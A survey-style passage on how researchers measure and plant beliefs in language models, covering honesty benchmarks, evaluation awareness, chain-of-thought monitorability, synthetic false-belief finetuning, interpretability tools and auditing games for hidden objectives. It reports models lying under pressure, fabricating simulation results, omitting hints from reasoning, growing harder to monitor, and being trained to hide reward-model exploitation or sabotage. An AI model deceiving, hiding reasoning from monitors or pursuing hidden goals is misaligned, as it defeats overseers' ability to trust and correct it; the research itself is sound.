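Later models vary more widely. The leaderboard for Scale AI's *MASK*, last updated in September 2025, gives Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning a score of 95.3% for not lying, compared with 42.6% for Mistral Medium 3. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* reports 2026 tests of seven newer models. Most fitted the old pattern, in which more computing power goes with more lying, but two were much more honest than it predicted.

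A high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model states its beliefs. Scale AI counts a response as not lying if it is evasive or if the model has no consistent belief, and these cases make up about 25–35% of responses. A model could therefore improve its score by becoming less consistent when it isn't under pressure. In another 27% of the leaderboard's cases, the prompt supplies the facts, and the researchers assume that the model believes them without asking it.

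The pressure helps to rule out one explanation of the neutral answers, that the model agrees with whatever the user seems to want. That explanation looks unlikely if the model keeps its answer when the user would clearly prefer another. But a changed answer is ambiguous, because the model might have changed its mind. Ren and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving out prompts that claim to offer new evidence. They also define belief as the consistent answer a model gives without pressure, so MASK can't detect a model that consistently misreports its beliefs even without pressure.

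### Bets and decisions

The probability a model states might be unrelated to what it does. To check, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, described patients to several models and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate chat, they asked each model to diagnose the patient as ill or healthy, or to decline to decide. They made no assumptions about how heavily each model weighs each kind of mistake.

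The model should still choose "ill" more often as its stated probability of illness rises, and that probability should reflect all the model's information about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model states a 30% chance of heart disease for each patient in two groups but diagnoses it only in one group, and the patients in that group really are ill more often. Its decisions must then have used information that its stated probabilities left out.

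In all 16 combinations of model and medical task, there was some sign that the model's decisions contained information about who was ill that its stated probabilities left out. When the researchers used the stated probabilities to predict who was ill, adding the model's decisions reduced the error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, and by about 5% for DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 with high reasoning. Decisions clearly moved in the right direction as the stated probability changed in nine of the 16 combinations, and clearly broke that rule in only one.

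Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number, the model's degree of belief, could predict many different responses. They used three kinds of question: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher result. For each case, they gave the model 16 separate prompts. In some they asked how likely the event was, and in others they asked for decisions or offered bets. They estimated the degree of belief from some of the responses and used it to predict the others.

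For the most capable models, these predictions ranked the cases correctly about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They remained accurate when the researchers fitted their method to two of the subjects and tested it on the third. Less capable models were much less predictable.

Several of the prompts described the same choice in different words. For example, a prompt might offer the model a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one if not. If the model's credence that the patient is ill is *p*, the bet is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, so the model should accept whenever *p* is above 1/3. It should make the same choice if the prompt tells it to act above a probability of 33.3%, or says that missing an illness is twice as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the choice was presented as a bet. These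 differences were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder compare in detail.

In their results, one stated probability from the best models provided more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. A researcher can therefore learn a lot by asking a strong model one question, but only because researchers have already asked it many others and found its responses consistent with one another.

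Tests like these make it unlikely that the stated number is unconnected to the rest of the model's behaviour. They don't show that the model has an internal state with that content, since a large enough lookup table could produce the same responses. Yamin and colleagues add that a sophisticated model could pass their tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

### Is the model only playing a part?

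A model that writes a misleading press release may be playing a role, just as an actor can play Macbeth without believing he is king of Scotland. Its neutral answers could also be a performance, because developers train models to act as helpful assistants.

The best reply to the objection that a model is only playing a role is to look for what stays the same when the role changes. After GPT-4o had answered under pressure in the MASK benchmark, Ren and colleagues asked it to step out of the role and say whether its answer had been true. Its assessment matched the benchmark's classification 83.6% of the time, which suggests that GPT-4o could usually still access the answer it had given in neutral conditions. If a model relies on the same answer in every role and in its bets, a dispositional account of belief gives us little reason to call that answer a pretence.

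Some answers will differ from role to role, and the beliefs behind them might belong to the character and not to the model. Smolin and Wilder mention this possibility, and also that beliefs might belong to the underlying model or to a single conversation. They ran a test that bears on the last possibility. They had two models write several different pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers about a case depended on which piece of reasoning the model had just written. The same model can therefore form different beliefs from the same facts in different chats, which may partly explain why probabilities from separate chats don't always add up.

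### Is it repeating what people say?

A model might answer that mammoths are extinct only because people usually write that. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) develop this doubt, arguing that the internal states of a model trained only to predict text can represent the world but aren't beliefs. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. The function of every internal state in such a model is to help predict text, so a false representation that improves the predictions isn't defective.

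They think later training can change this. When people rate a model's answers partly on whether they are true, training selects internal states that help the model be truthful, and those states can become beliefs. If they are right, ChatGPT may have beliefs, but the text-only models that Imran and colleagues tested probably don't.

Researchers can also ask about things that nobody has written about. For example, if a model works out which invented protein fits the results of an invented experiment, it can't be repeating an answer from its training data. This reply is weaker for questions that many people get wrong, because an evaluation simulator, like the one in the weather example, would repeat its developers' mistakes.

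### Does it know it is being tested?

A model that thinks it is being tested may give the answers it thinks the testers want. *Smarter models lie less* raises this worry about MASK, where the best models already scored close to full marks. A sufficiently capable model might recognise that the scenarios are fictional and pretend to be honest.

One response is to make the tests more realistic. Ren and colleagues had people write the pressure prompts and avoided placeholder names such as "John Doe" and "ABC Company". But models are getting better at spotting tests, and a neutral quiz question is hard to disguise.

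A better reply is that some results are much harder to fake than others. A model can pretend to be honest or ignorant, but it can't repeatedly identify the right protein without the information it needs. Its success is evidence that it has that information, even if it suspects a test. Such suspicion is therefore a bigger problem for tests of honesty and for any claim that a model lacks a belief. Checking for suspicion that a model doesn't mention requires looking inside it.

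### What written reasoning adds

If a model gives a patient a 20% chance of kidney disease, its written reasoning, unlike the number itself, may show that it noticed the patient's high blood pressure but overlooked their age. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective for catching misbehaviour than watching only its actions and final outputs. In its August 2026 investigation, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, inferred the motives of OpenAI's agents mainly from transcripts.

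A model's reasoning often affects its answer, which is why different pieces of reasoning led Smolin and Wilder's models to different probabilities. Gemma 4 31B also needed written reasoning to update correctly in the protein test. But a model's account of what it has done can be false. In a harder version of that test, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly recognised that it would need to run a simulation. It had no way to run one, so it made up results and reported them as real. When Filbry and colleagues let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the ideal observer.

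A model's reasoning can also leave out what determined its answer. To measure this, researchers can add a hint to a question and, when the hint changes the model's answer, check whether the reasoning mentions it. When Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and the rates apply to hints, not to reasoning in general. Still, they show that a model can use information without saying so in its reasoning. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues propose a broader set of tests, some based on similar interventions, and warn that changes in training or further scaling could make reasoning less revealing.

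Late 2026 reports from Anthropic on Claude Mythos 5.2 and from OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra suggest that this is happening. *Astra is hard to monitor* says that Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at working without written reasoning and at controlling what it writes. OpenAI attributes the change to greater capability, not to the model's new architecture or to training that put direct pressure on the reasoning. The post objects that OpenAI has not considered another possible cause, that the training data may now contain many descriptions of laboratories monitoring their models' reasoning.

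Both abilities make a model's written reasoning weaker evidence of its beliefs. A model that needs to write less may be guided by a belief that is missing from its reasoning, and one that can control what it writes may state a belief it doesn't hold. So when Astra writes that it trusts a user's story, researchers have more reason than they had with Sol to check whether it also acts as if the story were true.

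## Experiments that plant or shift a belief and then look for it

Nobody has an independent record of what a language model believes, but researchers can still test measures of belief. They can do something that should make a particular belief stronger or weaker, then see whether the measures change as expected. Someone can check an unmarked thermometer in much the same way, by moving it from cold water to warm water and seeing whether the reading rises, without knowing either temperature.

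If a measure doesn't change after researchers try to plant or shift a belief, either the measure missed the new belief or the model never acquired it. Researchers therefore usually compare several measures, some taken from inside the model and some from its behaviour.

### Training on documents from a false world

Suppose researchers want a model to believe that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (232°C), although the usual temperature is 350°F (177°C). Training the model on that one sentence might teach it only to repeat the sentence, so in synthetic document finetuning the researchers have a second language model describe, over several paragraphs, a world in which the claim is true. The second model then writes thousands of documents that could exist in that world, including news articles and textbook chapters. The researchers train the first model to predict the text of these documents,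 much as it was originally trained on real text.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to implant 24 false claims, mostly one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim they used 40,000 synthetic documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages to make the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description did about as well on direct questions as models trained on many kinds of document, but were much worse at applying the claim elsewhere.

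They compared this with prompting and direct weight editing, which both take less compute. For prompting, another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that a model reads at the start of a conversation), and the researchers used the most effective one. For weight editing, they replaced the model's association between cakes and 350°F with one between cakes and 450°F.

### How deep a planted claim goes

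Slocum and colleagues first checked whether the models used the claim when nobody asked about it. For example, they asked the models to write software for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at their operating temperature. Prompted models and document-trained models both used the false temperature. Directly edited models mostly didn't, and had often picked up only one consequence of a claim.

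Next they challenged the planted claims. They told a model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the claim, or had Claude argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, while document-trained models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade Claude. Making a model think for longer had little effect. Qwen3-32B once noted that 350°F was the common advice and still settled on 450°F.

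For the internal test, the researchers used truth probes. Probes trained on general knowledge usually classified the planted claim as true and the real fact as false. In a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model and added 20 topics they hadn't touched. They trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics, then tested them on the remaining one. Because some implanted claims were true, a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which claims had come from synthetic documents. The table gives the results for document training.

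| Kind of claim | Example | Survives challenge | Ordinary probe | Harder probe test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | usually | classified as true | no false claims detected |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | usually | classified as true | 3 of 5 missed |
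| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | usually | mostly classified as true | detected |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | often not | often classified as false | detected |

Plausible claims therefore came closest to ordinary beliefs. Models trained on obvious falsehoods sometimes treated them as true in one task and false in another. For example, the model trained on the gravity claim used an inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but recognised the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

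Even if a probe separates planted claims from real knowledge, that doesn't show that the model disbelieves the planted claims. Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to examine one of the harder probes and found that the probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal something seems. The synthetic documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have been responding to their tone.

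A different problem with the ordinary probes is that they gave similar readings for prompted and document-trained models, even though the prompted models often dropped the claim when challenged. The post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that putting a false fact in the system prompt doesn't make a model believe it in the sense that matters. If so, the probes were detecting something more like "true according to this conversation". Alternatively, the prompted models may have believed the claim, but too weakly to keep believing it when challenged.

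Slocum and colleagues also put a notice at the top of every training document warning the model that the document was synthetic and meant to instil a false belief. This weakened belief in the obvious falsehoods but had little or no effect on the rest, even though the model could explain, when asked, that the documents were untrustworthy. By contrast, when they trained the model on chats that told it to pretend the claim was true, it stopped acting as if it believed the claim once they removed that instruction. The tests can evidently distinguish at least this kind of pretence from a planted belief.

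Planting a belief may also make probes less reliable. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that such training makes true and false statements harder to separate with a linear probe, including statements unrelated to the planted one. A change in a probe's reading after training could therefore come partly from this loss of separation, and not only from a change in belief.

### One model for many false claims

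Document training needs a new run for every set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe whatever appears in a special tag in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, each preceded by a tag containing the relevant claim. They then put new claims in the tag, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and gave the model tasks such as planning an itinerary for a travel guide to Canada's capital.

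A response counted as belief only if it acted on the claim and never gave the prompt as its source, even in the written reasoning. On simple questions, the rate of belief was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. From 100 to 10,000 claims, each tenfold increase added about 0.1. But beliefs from training on many claims were weaker under pushback than those from training on a single claim.

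Sutradhar and Roger also looked inside, using the Jacobian lens to count how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" surfaced in the middle layers. When the original model had a false claim in its tag, these words came up far more often than without one. In the trained model they were about as rare as for true claims. A useful control was a model trained in the usual way on one false claim, which showed few of these words for that claim and many for other false claims. So the lens distinguished a model that merely had a claim in its prompt from one trained to accept it, which Slocum and colleagues' ordinary probes had failed to do. (The models and prompts were different, so this isn't a direct contest between the two methods.)

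The trained model still sometimes wrote that "the provided facts" supported its answer. Sutradhar and Roger therefore added a training stage that rewarded it for acting on the claim without mentioning the tag. Its belief rate rose on most tests and matched ordinary document training on some. But a model that had only learned not to mention the tag would earn the same reward. Sutradhar and Roger used different questions for the final tests, but they still warn that training against a measure of belief makes that measure harder to trust. The lens count was not part of the reward, so it is better evidence here.

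They also don't claim that the model believes statements about its own situation, such as whether it is in a test, because its behaviour can't show whether it believes them or is just going along with them. In their first safety experiments, putting such statements in the tag did not clearly work better than putting them in an ordinary system prompt.

### Turning activations into sentences

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describe an activation in a few short paragraphs without anyone specifying what to look for. An "activation" here means the whole list of numbers at one token in one layer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build each autoencoder from two copies of the model under study, a verbaliser and a reconstructor. The verbaliser takes in an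 activation and writes an explanation, and the reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from the explanation alone.

If *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* the reconstruction, training minimises the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², the squared distance between them. The researchers report the result as the share of variance recovered:

1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

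where *h̄* is the average activation. Guessing *h̄* every time scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The trained autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their squared error was 20–40% of what guessing the average would give.

The formula doesn't require the explanations to be true, or even readable, so the two copies of the model could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on text summaries written by another Claude model, which gave a score of about 0.3–0.4, and then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far. They also tested for a code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the words' meaning.

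The explanations still contain many false claims. For text about Korea's Joseon dynasty, one named a historical source that the text didn't mention. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only claims about the text the model had read, so nobody knows how often the explanations are wrong about what the model was thinking.

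### Shifting a model's suspicion that it is in a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the autoencoder to look for evaluation awareness that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't express. They took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, generated an explanation for each token, and had another model check the explanations for signs of awareness of a test. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one explanation showed such signs. They then changed the situation in three ways that should make the model more or less confident that it was being tested.

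A comparison of 16 evaluations with transcripts from real users found measured awareness of being tested above 5% on 10 of the evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never wrote that it might be in a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports measured awareness of 16% on a test of destructive actions in coding, 26% on the popular coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% in ordinary conversations on Anthropic's website. The method flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

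In a steering experiment, researchers added or subtracted a pattern of activations associated with being tested. On all six evaluations in the main comparison, measured awareness of being tested rose when they added the pattern and fell when they subtracted it.

The researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. A multiple-choice chemistry problem, for instance, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every case, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

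The measure therefore changes as expected, but it might be tracking something simpler than a belief. The two flagged coding sessions show that talking about evaluations can be enough to trigger it. One of the explanations that the researchers counted as aware mentioned the conventions of questions in the style of MMLU, a well-known set of exam questions. A model could notice that a question looks like an exam question without concluding that it is being examined, as a student might when reading an old exam question in a textbook. The steering result has a similar weakness, because adding a pattern linked to tests should make the explanations mention tests whether or not it changes what the model believes.

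Rewriting the prompts is a better manipulation because it changes the model's evidence. But it also removes exam-like wording, which could lower the measure by itself. A cleaner test, as with the staged blackmail emails, would add evidence of real use without changing the wording.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the percentages aren't calibrated. A figure of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time. One reason is that a single token is enough to flag a transcript. If each token's explanation independently had a 1% chance of indicating awareness, the rule would flag 39% of transcripts that were 50 tokens long and 63% of those that were 100 tokens long, with no change in the model. They recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

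On a blackmail test similar to the one used with the Jacobian lens, the tool found less awareness of being tested than the model had openly expressed. This is partly because it sampled only 50 tokens from a response of thousands, which can easily miss the sentence where the model voices its suspicion. But even the explanations at tokens right next to such sentences didn't mention the suspicion. In another run of the same test, however, Claude wrote nothing about being tested, while an explanation described "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

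Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer the autoencoder over simply asking the model afterwards whether the scenario was a test. The question might prompt the model to connect clues it hadn't connected while responding, and a deceptive model might lie.

### Rewriting a belief

The same tool can also edit a belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, using a system prompt with a formula that rewarded even ones. The model always gave an odd number when the formula was removed, but almost always gave an even one when it was present. In those cases the model never mentioned the reward, although the tool's explanations did.

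Researchers took the explanation at the end of the formula and changed "reward" to "penalty". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations at that token only. Odd answers became much more common, and a random change to the activations had a smaller effect.

This is stronger evidence than an earlier edit, in which replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" in an explanation often led the model to change its poem's rhyme to match. That edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. The word "penalty" has no such direct link to odd numbers, so the later edit seems to have changed something the model used to choose its answer.

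It isn't clear whether the edit made the model expect a penalty for even numbers or only erased the information about the reward. The user had asked for an odd number, so the model would have gone back to odd numbers in either case. Asking for any whole number might separate these explanations, because a model that expects a penalty for even numbers should still favour odd ones. The original behaviour also depends on the size of the reward and on small details of how the model runs, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on the public version of Opus 4.6.

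### Finding a planted objective

Researchers can plant an aim as well as a belief, then ask people who haven't been told the aim to identify it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues published an auditing game using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose secret objective was to exploit errors in reward models. Reward models are networks that score a model's answers during training in place of human raters.

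The developers first planted a belief by training the model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which described 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. These included a preference for recipes with chocolate and one against telling users to see a doctor. The developers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide why. An auditor can't win just by noticing a symptom, such as the model repeatedly adding chocolate to recipes. The auditor has to discover that the model knows it is exploiting reward models' errors.

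Four teams of people played the original game, and three found the objective. The game is hard to repeat with the same people because they already know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes a version played by an AI agent, which won 13% of the time. The agent tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for looking inside the model and for searching its training data were essential to these wins. But the internal tool, a sparse autoencoder, helped only if its own training data included the documents about the Oxford study, so it may have worked mainly as an indirect way to search those documents.

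Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game in 2026 with a different agent and with internal tools they had trained only on general text. Without access to the target's training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder won 12–15% of the time. According to Anthropic, agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other internal tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, saw that it included chocolate, and found explanations that linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models.

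Training data helped agents more when they could search only the data from the first phase of training, which contained the planted documents. These agents often looked up "reward model" and found the study almost at once. Agents with all the data did worse because they assumed that the problem came from later training and searched there. The autoencoder raised the success rate for this second group but not for the first.

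Some of the information in these explanations may have come from the verbaliser's own weights rather than from the activations. The verbaliser began as a copy of the target, so its weights contained traces of the Oxford study, and some of its explanations named the study even when the prompt was as general as "What is your hidden goal?" Researchers could check this by giving the same verbaliser activations from a version of Haiku without the planted objective. If it still mentioned biased reward models, the mentions would be poor evidence about the target's state at that moment, though they would still reveal what the target had learned, which is enough to win the game.

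The results also depended on the layer. An autoencoder trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model described particular preferences, but only one trained on a layer just before the middle described the idea of reward-model bias.

### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that takes in another model's activations and answers questions about them. Anthropic trained oracles to answer questions about a model that had received particular instructions (such as to act like a pirate), answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and predict the words before or after a given token, all from activations alone.

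In one test, researchers had trained a target model to give hints about a secret word without stating it. They fed the oracle the activations at the marker that opens the model's reply and asked, "What is the secret word?" Oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four tests of this kind. On the fourth, ordinary prompting could already get the secret out of the model.

These oracles were trained on the original model, before it learned any secrets, so they couldn't have picked up the secret word in their own training. In that respect, the result is more convincing than the autoencoder's success in the auditing game. But an oracle can still infer things that the target hasn't. Suppose a model represents several clues that a user is Irish but has never combined them. An oracle asked for the user's nationality might combine them itself and answer "Irish", and a researcher would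 then credit the target with a belief it didn't have.

The oracle can also base a guess on the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their own oracles' scores by about 10%, and that the oracles sometimes made up confident answers. A natural language autoencoder gets no question, so if its explanations mention that a user is Irish, a question can't have suggested it.

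### Comparing tools on 56 models

A single auditing game can't show which tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two ways of training the model not to confess. The behaviours included flattering users, favouring Russia's interests and giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's 10 final guesses was right.

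| Tools the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus varied openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus messages the model writes as the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools use only inputs and outputs, with a second AI model supplying a wide range of inputs. When the agent had to think of the inputs itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Internal tools, including activation oracles and sparse autoencoders, helped on some models. For one that was secretly sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one run out of 16 with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. On the models with the stronger training against confession, internal tools on average made the agent slightly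 worse. (The benchmark predates natural language autoencoders.)

A tool can find relevant evidence and still score low, because the agent using it may not follow that evidence up. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a gap between the tool and the agent. In one case, the hidden behaviour was cheating on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into the code. A sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

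The success of the best method, continuing raw text, also depended partly on how the models were trained. It worked in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, probably because these models wrote more text like those documents. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

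Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game in which black-box tools weren't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Models that make no effort to hide are easier to identify. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a January 2026 test in which a person working with an AI agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly, and didn't flag two harmless ones.

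### From planted beliefs to natural ones

To test a lie detector, researchers need statements they know to be lies and others they know to be honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that we currently lack such examples for AI systems and that collecting them faces several obstacles. They think the proposed workarounds are valuable but seem insufficient on their own. Researchers also need to know what a model believes before they can label a false statement it makes, because the statement is deceptive only if the model doesn't believe it.

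Researchers who try to plant a belief know what they trained the model on, but not whether the model came to believe it. The model that learned the false law of gravity, for example, answered physics problems as if it believed the law but criticised the text as if it didn't. To decide whether the planting worked, researchers rely on answers, probes and similar evidence, which are the measures they want to test. The auditing games avoid some of this circularity because the winning answer is a fact about how the developers trained the model. A win therefore shows that a tool can uncover the results of training, which may or may not amount to a belief.

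Planted beliefs may also be unusually easy to find. Slocum and colleagues could often find a planted claim by asking the model whether it had any surprising beliefs. In models trained without precautions such as the added web pages, the claim also showed up in activations for unrelated text. Beliefs that a model picks up from scattered sources in ordinary training probably leave fewer traces. Sheshadri and colleagues make the same point about their own models, whose hidden behaviours came from short, narrow training.

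The case for extending these results from planted beliefs to natural ones is therefore strongest for claims like those about Indonesia and Dustin Johnson, which even the harder probes often couldn't distinguish from real knowledge. It is much weaker for a belief such as "I am being tested", which no experiment here has clearly planted.

Some evidence comes from models that researchers had not deliberately altered. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The autoencoder's explanations suggested that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. One message mentioned vodka, but "Russian" appeared in the explanations before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The explanations led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they later found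 examples in which someone had translated a foreign user's message into English but left the reply in the original language. This confirms that the explanations pointed to a real cause, but it is less clear that the model believed anything about the user, since such data could also teach it to switch languages in response to certain cues.

Arithmetic offers a better check because the right answer is known. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. According to the explanations, it had worked out 491 before using the calculator and then relied on that answer. A separate method, which traces how features inside the model contribute to its output, gave the same result. The explanations also referred to deception, but only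 at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. Whether this was deception at all is disputable, since the model gave the correct answer it had calculated but let the user think it had come from the calculator.

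## Is talk of belief justified only where an internal model is found?

Suppose a nursing robot runs on a language model and fetches pills from the second drawer on the left. A nurse says that the robot believes the pills are in that drawer. An engineer objects that nobody has found an internal model of the ward in the robot's network. The engineer could be making any of three claims:

- The existence claim: if the robot has no internal model, it has no belief about the pills.
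- The evidence claim: the robot may have the belief, but nobody has the right to say so until someone has identified the model.
- The convenience claim: people can talk about the robot's beliefs because it is useful, but until someone has identified the model, they aren't stating a fact.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. In the 1860s, Gregor Mendel had good evidence that pea plants inherit separate factors from each parent, although nobody knew what the factors were made of. Similarly, the nurse could agree that belief requires an internal model and have good evidence that the robot has one without looking inside it. Someone who thinks beliefs are only tendencies to behave in certain ways has to reject the existence claim, but might still want to look inside a robot that could be pretending.

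### Does belief require an internal model?

The existence claim is close to the view of Jerry Fodor, who held that believing something means having an internal representation with that content and the right role in the mind. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that Fodor also required representations to influence behaviour in the ways everyday psychology would lead us to expect. If the robot represents the pills as being in the drawer and wants to give a patient their medicine, these two states together should cause it to go to the drawer.

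Part of Fodor's argument was that anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" also understands "Paul loves Jerry" (the example is Millière and Buckner's). Fodor explained this by proposing that thoughts, like sentences, consist of parts that people can rearrange. In 1988 he and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks either fail to account for this ability or account for it only by implementing a system of symbols. Some networks do seem to have learned something similar. Millière and Buckner describe a transformer that learned to follow chains of variables in short programs (if *a* equals *b* and *b* equals 7, then *a* equals 7), using steps that didn't depend on the particular variables or values. Philosophers still disagree about whether such a network has an inner language in Fodor's sense.

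Fodor's view doesn't support the existence claim as the engineer states it. An inner sentence such as "the pills are in the drawer" is a representation, but it isn't a model, because it doesn't mirror how the ward is arranged. A defender of the claim would do better to require some kind of suitable representation.

In 1981 Ned Block gave the best-known argument that internals matter. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would pass any conversational test that fits within that length, but Block thought it obviously had no intelligence. Program C is a small machine of this kind. If Block is right, two systems can behave identically in every such test though only one has a mind, so the difference must lie in what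 happens inside them.

This supports a weak version of the existence claim. Block's machine suggests that the wrong kind of processing can rule out a mind, but not that the right kind has to include a model of the world. The argument also relies on a judgement about an imaginary machine, and philosophers' judgements about such cases differ. Schwitzgebel points out in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* that, on a purely behavioural view, even a being made of solid balsa wood would have beliefs if it always acted and reacted as a believer does.

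Neural networks raise a different problem. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in 1990 that everyday psychology treats beliefs as separate states. Suppose Alice wants to send email and talk to her research assistant, and believes she can do either at her office. If she goes there, we assume that one of these beliefs could have caused her to go while the other played no part. They trained a small network to judge whether 16 sentences, such as "dogs have fur", were true, then trained another on the same sentences plus one more. The weights of the two networks differed throughout, and no part of the second network corresponded to the extra sentence. Since the same weights contributed to every judgement, it made little sense to ask which stored belief had produced an answer. They concluded that if human memory works like this, people have no beliefs as ordinarily understood.

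Later research suggests that a network's activations can be less tangled than this. For example, Nanda and colleagues could change the owner of a single Othello disc. Stored facts seem harder to separate. Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when it was given the words "Rome has a tower called" to continue, it didn't write "the Eiffel Tower". The edit had changed more than a single memorised sentence, but it hadn't changed everything that a change in an ordinary belief would.

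A system may have beliefs even if the facts it stores can't be separated from one another. If neuroscientists discovered that human memory works like the network with the 17 sentences, few of us would conclude that nobody has ever believed dogs have fur. It would be more reasonable to give up the assumption that each belief is a separate state. Chalmers likewise thinks beliefs and desires would still be central to how people explain each other.

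Daniel Dennett's example of a chess program also counts against that assumption. A programmer had remarked that a rival's program wanted to get its queen out early. This was useful for an opponent to know, although no single rule produced the tendency. Dennett called this way of describing a system the intentional stance. An observer works out what the system ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. In Dennett's view, a system is a believer if this method reliably predicts what it does. The example shows that a system can have an attitude that no single representation encodes, but because the program did contain explicit representations of the game, it doesn't show that a system without any representations could have beliefs.

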